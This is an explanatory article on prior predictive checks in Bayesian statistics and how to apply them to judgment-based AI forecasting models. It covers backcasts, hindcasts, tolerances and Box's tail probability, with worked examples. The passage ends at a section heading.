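# Prior predictive checks for judgment-based forecasting models

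## What a prior predictive check is

A prior predictive check tests a probabilistic model before it is fitted to data. The modeller simulates data from the model's assumed inputs and asks whether the real world could plausibly have produced similar data. Statisticians devised the check for Bayesian analysis, where the model is fitted afterwards. It also suits models that are never fitted, such as those behind many forecasts of artificial intelligence.

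In a judgment-based forecasting model, a person lists the uncertain quantities that the answer depends on, such as how fast spending on AI training will grow, and writes down a probability distribution for each. A set of equations turns values for these quantities into an outcome, such as the year in which AI systems reach some level of ability. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from its distribution, runs the equations, and repeats this thousands of times. Each set of picked values is a *draw*, and the spread of outcomes over all the draws is the forecast. If AI systems reach the chosen level before 2035 in 3,000 of 10,000 draws, the forecaster reports a 30 percent chance.

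In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is the probability distribution assigned to an uncertain quantity before comparing the model with data, so the input distributions just described are priors. The *likelihood* measures how probable the recorded data would be under each possible set of input values. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product into a new distribution over the inputs, the *posterior*, which gives more weight to values that fit the record. A judgment-based model usually has only the prior. The event it forecasts has not happened, so there is no record of it to learn from. Its equations also tend to give one number per year without specifying how far a measurement might scatter around it, so there is no likelihood even for the quantities that do have a record. The forecaster may well have studied past trends when choosing each distribution, but nothing in the procedure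 ensures that the distributions reproduce those trends when they run together.

### The definition and the recipe

Write θ for the full set of inputs and y for the data the model could produce. The *prior predictive distribution* is

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the probability of each possible data set once the inputs have definite values. The integral is an average: take the data that each θ would generate, and weight them by how probable the forecaster thinks that θ is. Hardly anyone solves it on paper. It is enough to draw θ from the prior, simulate y from the model with that θ, and repeat. The accumulated y values are a sample from p(y), and a *prior predictive check* compares that sample with what people know about the world.

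*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth, 2019) gives a small example. Measurements follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prior for σ is uniform between 1 and 2. The computer draws a value of μ and a value of σ from these priors, uses them to generate one data point, saves it, and repeats this 100,000 times. The saved points have a standard deviation of about 1.8, wider than the average σ of 1.5, because they reflect uncertainty about the mean as well as the scatter around it.

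In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, Gelman (2024) insists on distinguishing two readings of p(y | θ). It is the data model, which generates data, when θ is fixed and y varies, and it is the likelihood when y is fixed at the recorded values and θ varies. Fitting requires only the likelihood, but every predictive check requires the data model. In a forecasting model with deterministic equations, the data model is trivial because each θ yields only one y, so all the spread in p(y) comes from the inputs.

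When a model assumes a constant but unknown growth rate, each simulated history has to keep the rate it draws for the entire run. Drawing a new rate each year would let high and low years cancel out and make the histories look far too alike, which matters a good deal for forecasts over many years. Richard Artner, whose questions Gelman was answering, imagined a bag of three dice with a 1 on one, two and three of their faces respectively. Someone can pick a die, roll it and put it back each time, or pick one die and keep rolling it, as in the growth model. A single roll shows a 1 with probability 1/3 either way. But the probability of rolling no 1s in ten rolls is 1.7 percent under the first procedure and 6 percent under the second, because someone who keeps rolling the die with only one 1 will see few 1s throughout.

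A *posterior predictive check* differs in its first step, drawing θ from the posterior instead of the prior, so the simulated data come from a model already fitted to the record. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the Stan modelling language, fits a Poisson model (a standard model for counts, in which the variance must equal the mean) to data with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The fitted model reproduces the mean well, but none of the simulated data sets is as spread out as the real one. The check exposes a wrong equation even after the inputs have been fitted to the data. Because a prior predictive check does not fit the inputs first, a failure may lie in the input distributions or in the equations. The Stan guide treats the prior check as the limiting case of a posterior check with no data.

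### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the "device of imaginary results" in 1950. A person who cannot put a number on a prior imagines the result of an experiment, asks what they would believe after seeing it, and works backward to the prior. Suppose someone doubts mind-reading so strongly that seeing a person guess a digit from 0 to 9 correctly five times in a row would leave them undecided. Someone guessing at random would do this about once in 100,000 tries, so their prior odds that the guesser was a mind-reader who never errs were about 1 to 100,000. Schad and colleagues trace the practice of judging priors by simulated data to this device.

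George Box turned the idea into a formal test. *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (Box, 1980) factors a Bayesian model into the posterior, which is used to estimate the inputs, and the predictive distribution, which is used to criticise the model. Box's test computes how far out in the tail of the predictive distribution the recorded data fell. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) held that posterior inferences are appropriate only after the predictive distribution has failed to discredit the model. Box (1982) explained that Bayesian estimation is conditional on the model, so it cannot by itself show that the model is wrong. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) places Box's test between earlier ideas of Geisser (1975) and the work of Evans and Moshonov (2006), who used the test to find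 conflicts between prior and data.

Most practitioners now learn a more visual version. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2019) plotted data simulated from the prior and checked whether the data made sense.

### Two things to compare with

The term "prior predictive check" refers to two practices. In one, the modeller compares simulations with domain knowledge, meaning what an informed person believes about the subject without consulting the data set. *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide to the Python library ArviZ, describes this version, in which the modeller draws from the prior, simulates data, plots the
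 results and uses domain knowledge to assess them. Schad and colleagues apply it to an experiment on how long people take to read a word. Times below 50 milliseconds or above 2,000 are implausible but not impossible, so a few of them in the simulations are harmless, but a large number means that the priors or the model need changing.

In the other practice, Box's, the modeller compares the simulations with the recorded data. A recent example is *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025), which tests, before any fitting, whether an observed data set is consistent with a model's prior predictive distribution. It does this by scoring the observed and simulated data sets on the same scale. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues allow for both comparisons in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*.

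Statisticians have two reasons to be wary of comparing the simulations with recorded data. First, if the modeller adjusts the prior until the simulations resemble the record and then fits the model to the same record, the data count twice. Unseld (2023), in *Designing Translational Animal Experiments by Bayesian Meta-Analytic Predictive Approaches*, acknowledges this problem for priors centred on the data. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, accordingly see it as an advantage that prior predictive checks need only simulations. Second, priors are often wide on purpose. The Stan guide warns against expecting simulations from the prior to match the data as closely as simulations from the posterior do, since that would require guessing the posterior in advance.

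Both reasons are weaker when the model is never fitted to data. A forecaster who never computes a posterior cannot count the data twice in computing it, though tuning the inputs to the record means the record can no longer serve as a test. The excuse for wide priors is even weaker. A statistician can tolerate some absurd simulations because the data will later rule them out. A judgment-based forecast has no such step, so a draw with an impossible past contributes its future to the published probabilities with the same weight as any other draw.

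### Air denser than water

The example that Gabry and colleagues used is the concentration of fine particles in the air, PM2.5, which are particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Satellites give estimates for the whole world, while ground monitors, which measure the concentration directly, stand only in some places. The model relates the two so that satellite estimates can stand in for monitors where there are none. For monitor *i* in region *j*, one of seven world regions,

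$$\log(\text{PM}_{2.5})_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{0j} + (\beta_1 + \beta_{1j})\, x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where x is the logarithm of the satellite estimate and ε is random error with standard deviation σ. The intercept β₀ and slope β₁ apply everywhere. The terms β₀ⱼ and β₁ⱼ let each region depart from them, by amounts whose typical sizes are τ₀ and τ₁.

The first set of priors is the kind modellers call "vague" and often choose to sound neutral. The intercept and the slope each get a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the variances τ₀² and τ₁² get an inverse-gamma(1, 100) distribution, which is very spread out over positive numbers. These priors are more extreme than they look, because the model works in logarithms, and a shift of 100 in a natural logarithm multiplies the concentration by about 10⁴³.

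At a site where the satellite estimate is 20 micrograms per cubic metre (μg/m³), x is about 3 and the simulated log concentration has a standard deviation of more than 300. In nearly half of the draws, each cubic metre of air contains over a tonne of dust, which makes the air denser than water. In almost as many draws, it contains less than a trillionth of a microgram. Fewer than one draw in a hundred falls between 1 and 1,000 μg/m³, a range that covers nearly any average a monitor would report.

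The second set of priors is tighter. The intercept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and τ₀ and τ₁ follow the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 1. The slope is centred on 1 because satellite estimates roughly track what monitors measure. At the same site, about half of the draws now fall between 1 and 400 μg/m³, but about one in twenty still exceeds 22,000 μg/m³ (about e¹⁰), far beyond the worst city smog.

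This is tolerable for the pollution model because the monitor readings will pull the posterior away from such values. It would be less tolerable in a forecast that used the priors without updating them.

### Why reasonable inputs give absurd results

Combining inputs in an equation can magnify uncertainty that looked harmless in each one. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some quantity grows by a factor of between 2 and 8 a year, which may seem like a reasonable range. If the rate holds for ten years, the total growth could be anywhere between a thousandfold and a billionfold.

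Adding inputs can have a similar effect even when the existing ones stay the same. Gelman and colleagues simulated a logistic regression, a model that adds up the effects of several yes-or-no factors and converts the sum into a probability. Every effect had the same prior, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 2 factors, the share of "yes" outcomes varied widely from one simulated data set to the next, which is appropriate for a weak prior. With 15 factors, the share clustered near 0 or 1, so the weak priors on individual effects had combined into a strong assumption that nearly everyone gives the same answer. When all 15 factors are present, the sum has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9, and a sum of 3.9 corresponds to a probability of 98 percent.

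Drawing each input independently also causes problems, because it pairs values that no expert would put together, such as a stagnant economy and AI spending that doubles every year, though each value may be plausible on its own. *Bayesian workflow* recommends joint priors over the inputs, which can rule out such pairs. However, *Generative Bayesian Modeling with Implicit Priors* (2024) notes that seemingly reasonable choices can still produce badly behaved joint priors, which are not easy to fix even in fairly simple models.

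Inspecting the inputs one at a time is therefore not enough, except in very simple models. The Stan guide gives a simple example, a model of a football league in which each team's scoring rate has a popular "uninformative" prior, gamma(0.5, 0.00001). In 19 of 20 simulated matches, the teams finish more than 100 goals apart, and in one the margin is 29,889. A careful reader could have caught this error without a simulation, because the prior's mean is 50,000 goals a match. Nobody could predict the dust-filled air as directly from the pollution priors, because it results from an intercept, a slope and a logarithm combined.

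*Observables*, which are quantities that the model implies and that people can measure, are also easier to judge than parameters. An air-quality scientist may have no opinion about τ₁, the typical size of regional departures from a slope on a logarithmic scale, but will immediately reject a prediction that air is denser than water. Gelman and colleagues likewise note that experts asked for their prior knowledge often find questions about measurable quantities easier to answer than questions about parameters that nobody can observe. Similarly, someone forecasting AI progress will find it hard to picture the yearly rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, but can look up how much computation the largest training run of a past year used.

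The analyst still has to choose which observable to look at, and Schad and colleagues call this more an art than a science. They also suggest that someone who distrusts an analysis can use the check to criticize it, by expressing the objection as a summary of the simulated data and seeing whether that summary takes implausible values. For instance, a reader who suspects that a forecast depends on implausible spending can compute the spending in every draw and count how many draws exceed what anyone has ever spent.

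## How to simulate the past from a model that was never fitted

A model that forecasts AI progress usually starts at the time of writing. The forecaster enters current conditions, such as how capable the best AI system is and how much computing power the leading company owns, and the equations project them forward. There is no simulated history to check until someone extends the model to earlier years.

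The model first has to produce a quantity that people have recorded. Nobody directly measures *effective compute*, which many models track. It is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by a factor for how much algorithms have improved. The equations also need a rule for dates before the model's start date, and past values of the *outside inputs*, which are quantities that the modeller supplies year by year instead of deriving, such as the number of researchers at AI companies. Finally, because the records are inexact, someone has to decide how far the model's results may differ from them.

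### How the record came about

In *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood*, Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman describe a prior predictive check that failed for the wrong reason. The check was on a model of a psychological test of risk-taking, in which a participant pumps up a balloon by pressing a button. Each pump raises the reward but may burst the balloon, and the participant can stop at any time and take the money. The model's two inputs govern how many pumps a person aims for and how much this varies, and each had a uniform prior from 0 to 10. Some simulated participants averaged nearly 200 pumps, while a real participant never went beyond 10, so the priors looked absurd.

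The simulation had not allowed balloons to burst. At the lowest risk in the experiment, 10 percent per pump, only 12 percent of balloons would survive 20 pumps, and fewer than one in a billion would survive 200. Once the simulated balloons could burst, the same priors gave reasonable results. The omission was easy to make because the published model did not mention the bursting probability. That probability is a known constant, so it does not affect the estimates of the inputs, but it is needed to simulate what an observer would see.

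AI records have similar hidden rules. A model may simulate the best system inside a company, while the record contains only systems that companies have released, often months later. The *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs, so it depends on whose working time counts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built two models for *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. One defined the time horizon by the speed of top experts, but METR, the organisation that compiled the record, had timed other people. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group's reply to a blogger, estimates that converting the model to METR's scale would raise its curves by a factor of perhaps 5. A reader who skipped the conversion could blame the input distributions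 for a gap between the simulations and the record that came from the definitions.

### Exact quantities and noisy measurements

A *pushforward check* looks at the spread of a quantity that follows exactly from the inputs. A full predictive check also adds measurement noise, so it compares simulated measurements with real ones. Usage varies, and *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) applies the name "pushforward" to checks on a summary of simulated data.

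Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*, ran both kinds on a model of an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school in 1978. The model divides the school's 763 boys into those still susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

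Here N is 763, β sets how fast the infection spreads, and γ sets how fast the boys recover. For any given β and γ, the equations produce a single course for the epidemic. The prior for β was normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the prior for γ was normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5, both cut off at zero.

Few people have an intuition for β, so the check used quantities that epidemiologists discuss. The average recovery time is 1/γ, which should be between half a day and 30 days. The basic reproduction number, β/γ, is the number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune, and it should be between 1 and 10. These priors put about 3 percent of draws outside the bounds for recovery time, but about a quarter outside the bounds for the reproduction number, which depends on both β and γ. Grinsztajn and colleagues thought the priors were probably too wide, but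 accepted them because the data would narrow them. They also plotted 1,000 simulated epidemics. In some, nearly every boy was in bed for two weeks, and in others the outbreak came late or died out quickly.

The checks so far are pushforward checks, which leave out the noise in the observations. The predictive check added noise to the daily number of boys in bed, using a negative binomial distribution, which lets counts vary widely around their expected value. Some simulated counts then exceeded 763, the total number of boys. The equations keep that total fixed, but the noise distribution has no upper limit. With a typical draw of its spread parameter, an expected count of 500 has a standard deviation of about 225. The fault did no harm here, but no pushforward check could have found it because it was in the noise.

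Influenza typically has a reproduction number between 1 and 2 and a recovery time of about a week. After fitting, Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated a reproduction number of 3.2 and a recovery time of 1.8 days for this outbreak. If they had required the typical values instead of setting loose bounds, they would have ruled out the ones that the data later supported.

### How much disagreement to allow

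For an AI forecast, the pushforward check is the natural place to start. It requires no assumption about noise, and it is enough when the simulated past is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Closer calls need a tolerance, because an exact curve will almost never pass through a recorded point, and the record itself may be someone's estimate. A simple way to supply one is to add two errors to the simulated value q at each date t:

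$$\log_{10} y_t = \log_{10} q_t + c + e_t$$

The error e is different at each date. It covers random mistakes in the record and the irregular timing of real events, such as the release of large AI systems. The scatter of the recorded points around their trend gives its size. The error c is the same at every date within one simulated history. It covers mistakes that shift the whole record together, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently companies use their chips.

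Suppose each error has a standard deviation of a factor of 2. Their combined standard deviation is then a factor of 2.7, and two standard deviations are a factor of 7. A recorded training run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore be compatible with simulated values from about 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵.

Growth rates need a different tolerance. The shared error c cancels, but e does not, and its effect shrinks as the time between measurements grows. The yearly growth factor is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 when two measurements are one year apart, but by only about 10 percent when they are ten years apart.

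The tolerance may need to be wider for old data than for recent data. The AI Futures Project gives less weight to time horizons from before GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, because METR measured them on a different kind of task. METR's data imply that GPT-3, an earlier model, had an 80 percent time horizon of 2 seconds, but the AI Futures Project thinks essentially zero would be more accurate. The forecaster should set the tolerance before comparing the model with the data, because almost any model passes if the tolerance can be widened afterwards.

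Some forecasters prefer not to put probabilities on their inputs. Bürkner and colleagues point out that they can use a set of plausible values instead of a prior. The check then shows which combinations of values reproduce the record, but not how probable those combinations are.

### The calculation

The same few lines serve for every procedure described below:

```
outside = staff, compute and other outside inputs, by date

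repeat 10,000 times:
    theta = one draw from the input distributions
    state = state of the world at the starting date
    c     = normal(0, s_shared)
    for each date from the starting date to the end date:
        q[date] = observable(state)
        y[date] = q[date] * 10^(c + normal(0, s_scatter))
        state   = state + dt * rate(state, theta, outside[date])
    save q and y
```

The pushforward check uses the saved values of q, and the predictive check uses those of y. A backcast uses a negative time step dt.

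A prior predictive check can be written in any programming language. Stan is mainly a tool for fitting models, but it can run the check without fitting anything. Stan's *Prior predictive checks* explains how to put the whole simulation in the "generated quantities" block, which draws random numbers directly, and run it with the fixed-parameter sampler. Running the fitting code with an empty data set gives the same result but takes more computation. Either way, the user has to supply the model's predictors from real data, because the model can't simulate them. In an AI forecast, the outside inputs serve as the predictors.

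### Running the model backward

A backcast starts from the present and runs the model's equations backward in time. If the model is a formula in time, this only requires entering negative times, so a quantity that doubles every 5 months in the forecast halves every 5 months in the backcast. If a system has a time horizon of 16 minutes today, a doubling time of 5 months implies that the horizon was about a quarter of a second five years ago, while a doubling time of 7.5 months implies that it was nearly 4 seconds. Both doubling times might seem reasonable to a forecaster, but the past horizons they imply differ by a factor of 16.

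The backcast needs past values of the outside inputs. If a company's staff grew slowly until 2022 and quickly afterwards, a backcast that assumes fast growth throughout will be wrong even if the equations are right. The AI Futures Project did not correct for changes in input growth when it backcast its original model, because it judged that effective compute had grown at a fairly constant rate. It included the correction in the successor model.

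A backcast passes through the present by construction, so a good match over the last year is weak evidence for the model. Backcasts also work badly for quantities near a ceiling. Suppose the odds that an AI system answers a benchmark question correctly double every six months. Current scores of 99 percent and 99.9 percent are hard to tell apart, but they imply past curves 20 months apart. If a model includes random events, each present has many possible pasts, and reversing the time step does not sample them correctly. Starting in the past and running forward works better in such cases.

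A formula for a feedback loop that was chosen for its future behaviour may give nonsense before the starting date, as when the AI 2027 model implied that AI tools had once slowed research down. A backcast can also miss a wrong assumption about a feedback's future strength if the feedback was too weak to noticeably affect past data.

### Starting earlier and running forward

In a hindcast, the modeller moves the starting date back several years, enters the state of the world at that time, and runs the model to the present. This is closer to how the model will be used, and it can handle randomness and ceilings. However, it needs more information, because the modeller must supply a starting value for everything the model tracks, including quantities that nobody was measuring then, such as how much AI tools sped up research.

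The modeller can set the outside inputs to what really happened, which tests the equations, or to what a forecaster would have projected at the time, which tests the whole forecast. The two can give very different results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model forecast artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, for 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With the newer figures, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A hindcast that used the true figures would not have revealed the error in Davidson's assumptions.

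The inputs themselves may also belong to the original starting date. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the next one, from 16 minutes to 32, takes 5 months. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take

$$T + Td + Td^2 + \dots = \frac{T}{1-d}$$

months, which is 50 months here. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. According to the model, the horizon was just under 4 seconds eight doublings ago, which was five and a half years before the present. A modeller who starts the hindcast there but keeps the 5-month doubling time will find that the horizon became infinite 16 months before the present. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* recommends tying the doubling time to the horizon instead of the date. The first doubling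 in the hindcast then takes 11.6 months, and the horizon becomes infinite 50 months from now, as in the original forecast.

Hindsight is harder to remove, because a forecaster who has watched AI progress for ten years cannot choose input distributions as if it were 2018. A successful hindcast therefore shows that the model can reproduce the period, but not that it would have predicted it.

### Comparing growth rates at the start

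A much quicker test uses only the first time step. For each draw, the modeller computes the observable's growth rate at the start of the simulation and compares it with the trend just before. This does not require reconstructing the past state of the world. The modeller needs past values of the outside inputs only for the period over which the trend was measured, because a change in them, such as a sudden hiring wave, could justify a jump in the growth rate.

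This test is good at finding double counting. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the recent rate of progress by 1.1 because AI tools now speed up research by 10 percent. The recent rate already includes that speedup, so the simulation starts about 10 percent too fast.

The main difficulty is choosing a period for the trend that is long enough to limit noise in the rate but short enough to show a real change. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI would be able to replace a company's entire coding staff in 2034 if time horizons kept growing exponentially, or in 2030 if they doubled about every 4 months, as in recent data. Kokotajlo suspected that the faster pace was temporary, because companies had been rapidly expanding one kind of training, reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so at the same rate. If he is right, a model that starts below the latest trend may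 be correct, so a mismatch needs an explanation but does not yet count as a failure.

### Checking the months since publication

Once a forecast has been public for a while, anyone can run it from its publication date to the present. This requires the exact published version of the code and input distributions, and the outside inputs for the months since publication. It is the only one of the four procedures in which the forecaster could not have seen the record beforehand.

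The comparison must use simulated output from the model itself. After *AI 2027* appeared, the AI Futures Project plotted new time horizons against a curve it had drawn separately as an illustration. It later found that the curve lay at the edge of the range its model produced.

By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had reported that time horizons at an 80 percent success rate had grown more slowly than its earlier median inputs implied. The slower growth explained 0.6 years of a five-year delay in its median forecast for a superhuman coder. The group noted that it had left out contrary evidence, the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50 percent horizon. So the result of a short forward run can depend on which of two closely related observables the modeller picks.

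A few months of data also cannot separate forecasts that differ greatly later. For example, one forecast might have a steady 5-month doubling time, and another a doubling time that starts at 5 months and shrinks by 10 percent at each doubling. After 10 months, the time horizon has grown 4-fold in the first forecast and 4.3-fold in the second, a gap well within measurement error. After 40 months, it has grown 256-fold in the first and about 40,000-fold in the second.

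### How far AI forecasters use these checks

A web search found no published AI forecasting model that reports a prior predictive check under that name. Some forecasters run parts of one under other names. The blogger titotal backcast the AI 2027 model after its release, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not done so before publishing. The project wrote that the test would have exposed a bug in the code, and that fixing this bug alone moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder back by nine months.

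The group has since used backcasts to choose inputs. For its next model, it chose a median of 0.92 for d, the ratio between successive doubling times, partly because 0.7 gave a poor backcast. It still treats backcasts as one consideration among several, because the time-horizon record is noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models. They recommended that institutions separate from the AI companies compare predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates, which amounts to repeating a forward run over the years. A forecaster can carry out the other three procedures before publishing, because they do not require new evidence.

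## How to decide that a simulated history is implausible

Ten thousand simulated histories are too many to judge by eye, so an analyst can reduce each one to a few numbers and decide in advance, as with the tolerance, which values would count against the model.

### Choosing what to measure and where to draw the line

A *summary statistic* is any number calculated from a data set, such as its average or largest value. Schad and colleagues choose the statistic, then set *extremity thresholds*, beyond which few simulated values should fall, before running the simulation. They tried this on priors of a kind that some reading studies use. The prior for the typical time to read a word was normal on a logarithmic scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. One standard deviation above the mean is 22 seconds for a single word, and two standard deviations are 135 hours. Most simulated times were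 either close to zero or above the threshold of 2,000 milliseconds. The simulated difference in reading time between two kinds of sentence, which the experiment was meant to measure, also often exceeded 2,000 milliseconds.

For a forecast of AI progress, useful statistics include the total growth of training compute over a decade, the largest jump in a single year, and the cost of the most expensive training run. The statistics should be closely related to whatever drives the forecast. If the arrival date depends mainly on compute, reproducing the number of AI researchers is a weak test of the model.

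A threshold should mark where values become hard to believe, and it only needs to be accurate to within an order of magnitude. Suppose a company starts with $1 million of AI chips. For its training compute to grow a billionfold in ten years, it would need $1 trillion of chips, even if each dollar bought 100 times as much computing power and training runs became ten times longer. So a billionfold is a reasonable upper threshold for growth over a decade, and no growth is a reasonable lower one. Experts who disagree about the likely value may still agree on the thresholds. If they don't, the forecaster can use the widest thresholds anyone proposes.

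The forecaster also has to decide how many implausible draws to accept. If nobody will fit the model to data, the limit can depend on how precisely the forecaster reports probabilities. For example, if 2 percent of draws are implausible, deleting them can change any published probability by at most about 2 percentage points, which is acceptable for a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5 points.

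Someone who tries enough statistics will eventually find one that fails. With 20 independent statistics and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Schad and colleagues suggest listing the summary statistics in a preregistration, a public plan that researchers file before collecting data. A forecaster could publish such a list before running the simulation.

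### Box's tail probability

Thresholds rely on domain knowledge. When there is also a record, Box's test measures how surprising it is under the model:

$$P = \Pr\left[\,p(y) \le p(y_{\text{rec}})\,\right]$$

P is the probability that a data set y, simulated from the prior predictive distribution p(y), is no more probable under the model than the recorded data set y_rec. It equals 1 if the recorded data set is the most probable outcome and is close to 0 if it is far out in the tail. P can also be computed for a single summary statistic, which is how a forecaster would normally use it.

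*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example with ten trials that can each succeed or fail. The prior for the success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. In the example, eight of the ten trials succeed. The prior predictive probabilities of eight, nine and ten successes are 0.00112, 0.00018 and 0.00001. Every other outcome is more probable than eight, so the tail probability is the sum of these three, 0.0013, which casts doubt on the model and especially on the prior.

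*Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022), a guide for people who test equipment for US homeland security, rejects a model when P falls below 0.05, which is a conventional but arbitrary cutoff.

Box also explained why comparing a model with its rivals is not enough. Suppose an analyst considers three models, and the data give them posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 99.8 percent. If a fourth model that nobody has thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three combined, the third model's probability is really about 0.1 percent. The tail probability requires no list of alternatives, so an analyst can use it to discredit a forecast even when every published rival is worse.

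### Prior–data conflict

In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) adapted Box's test to detect *prior–data conflict*, which exists when some input values would make the recorded data unsurprising, but the prior gives those values little or no probability. If the data would be surprising under every input value, the equations are probably wrong, and checking the prior makes no sense until someone has corrected them.

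Evans and Moshonov proved that once a summary contains all the information in the data about the inputs, the remaining details cannot reveal a prior–data conflict, because their distribution no longer depends on the prior. In a model with constant growth, the average growth rate contains nearly all the information about that input, so it is the statistic to check for a conflict. The scatter of individual years around the average tests the assumption of constant growth.

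An analyst who looks only at the fitted result can miss a conflict between the prior and the data. Theimer considers a system that has to work more than 90 percent of the time, with a prior equivalent to having seen 99 successes and one failure. If the system then works in only 85 percent of 80 trials, the fitted model still gives a probability above 90 percent that it meets the requirement, even though Box's test rejects the prior.

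Evans and Moshonov also argue that a prior should be checked even if it expresses someone's honest beliefs. That person may keep the prior if it conflicts with the data, but readers who rely on the analysis should know about the conflict.

Simulated histories can be implausible in three ways. The historical record may lie outside the simulated range. The range may be so wide that it includes impossible histories. Or each quantity in a history may look reasonable on its own while the combination is impossible.

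### When the record lies outside the range

Suppose a forecaster describes the yearly growth factor of training compute with a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The median is 3, and 90 percent of the probability lies between 1.5 and 6. In the record, compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year for ten years. These figures are invented, though the record is close to the actual growth since 2010, which the research organisation Epoch AI measured at a factor of 4.4 a year.

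On a natural-log scale, the distribution has a standard deviation of ln(2)/1.645, or 0.421. Each year's recorded growth is ln(4.5/3), or 0.405, above the median. Let z be the number of standard deviations between the record and the median for the whole decade. If the model draws one growth rate and keeps it for ten years, both the distance and the standard deviation are ten times as large:

$$z = \frac{10 \times 0.405}{10 \times 0.421} = 0.96$$

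In about 17 percent of draws, growth is then at least as fast as the recorded growth. The 90 percent interval for growth over the decade runs from a factor of 58 to 60 million, which includes the recorded factor of 3.4 million.

If the model draws a new rate every year, high and low years partly cancel, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of years:

$$z = \frac{10 \times 0.405}{\sqrt{10} \times 0.421} = 3.04$$

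The same input distribution that passes the check in one model fails it in the other. Only 0.1 percent of draws now grow as fast as the record, and the interval for the decade runs from about 6,600 to 530,000, well short of 3.4 million.

Forecasters often leave this assumption unstated. An input table that lists growth of "1.5 to 6 a year" fits both models, so a reader may have to check the code to learn which one the forecaster used. The forecaster may not have thought about it either. A person who is asked for a range might picture next year's growth, which can be unusually high or low, or the average over a decade.

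The uncertainty is probably partly about lasting differences in the growth rate and partly about yearly fluctuations. If each accounts for half of the variance, z is 1.3 and the upper tail is about 10 percent. The tail falls below 5 percent only when lasting differences account for less than about 27 percent of the variance.

If growth were drawn independently from this distribution each year, it would typically vary by a factor of about 1.5 around its median. Suppose the recorded yearly rates vary by a factor of only 1.2. Fewer than one simulated decade in 200 would be that steady, so the forecaster should reject the assumption of independent yearly rates before attributing the gap in average growth to the prior.

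The choice affects the forecast as well as the check. The chance that compute grows at least ten-million-fold over the next ten years is 11 percent with a single rate throughout, but about 1 in 17,000 with a new rate every year. A forecaster who switches to a single rate to pass the check also gets a much wider range of forecasts.

A longer record does not always make a conflict with the prior clearer. If yearly rates are independent, growth of 4.5 a year gives a z of 0.96 after one year, 2.2 after five and 3.04 after ten. If one rate lasts throughout, z stays at 0.96 however long the record is. This agrees with a general result, cited in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), that as data accumulate, the tail probability approaches the prior probability of input values whose prior density is no higher than the true value's. So if the true rate is only moderately far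 from the prior median, more data will never produce a conflict.

Allowing for measurement error can also change the tail probabilities. If the compute figures at the start and end of the decade may each be wrong by a factor of 2, the tail probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7 percent for independent yearly rates but barely changes for a lasting rate.

The result also depends on the scale, because Box's formula compares probability densities, which change when the analyst switches from growth factors to their logarithms. For the lasting rate, the formula gives a tail probability of 34 percent on the logarithmic scale but 20 percent on the ordinary scale. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) uses a version that avoids a related problem, the result's dependence on how the analyst summarises the data. However, *Weakly informative priors and prior-data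 conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes such a version as difficult to apply. For a single quantity, the easiest solution is to report the share of draws above the record, which is 17 percent on either scale.

### When the range is too wide or too narrow

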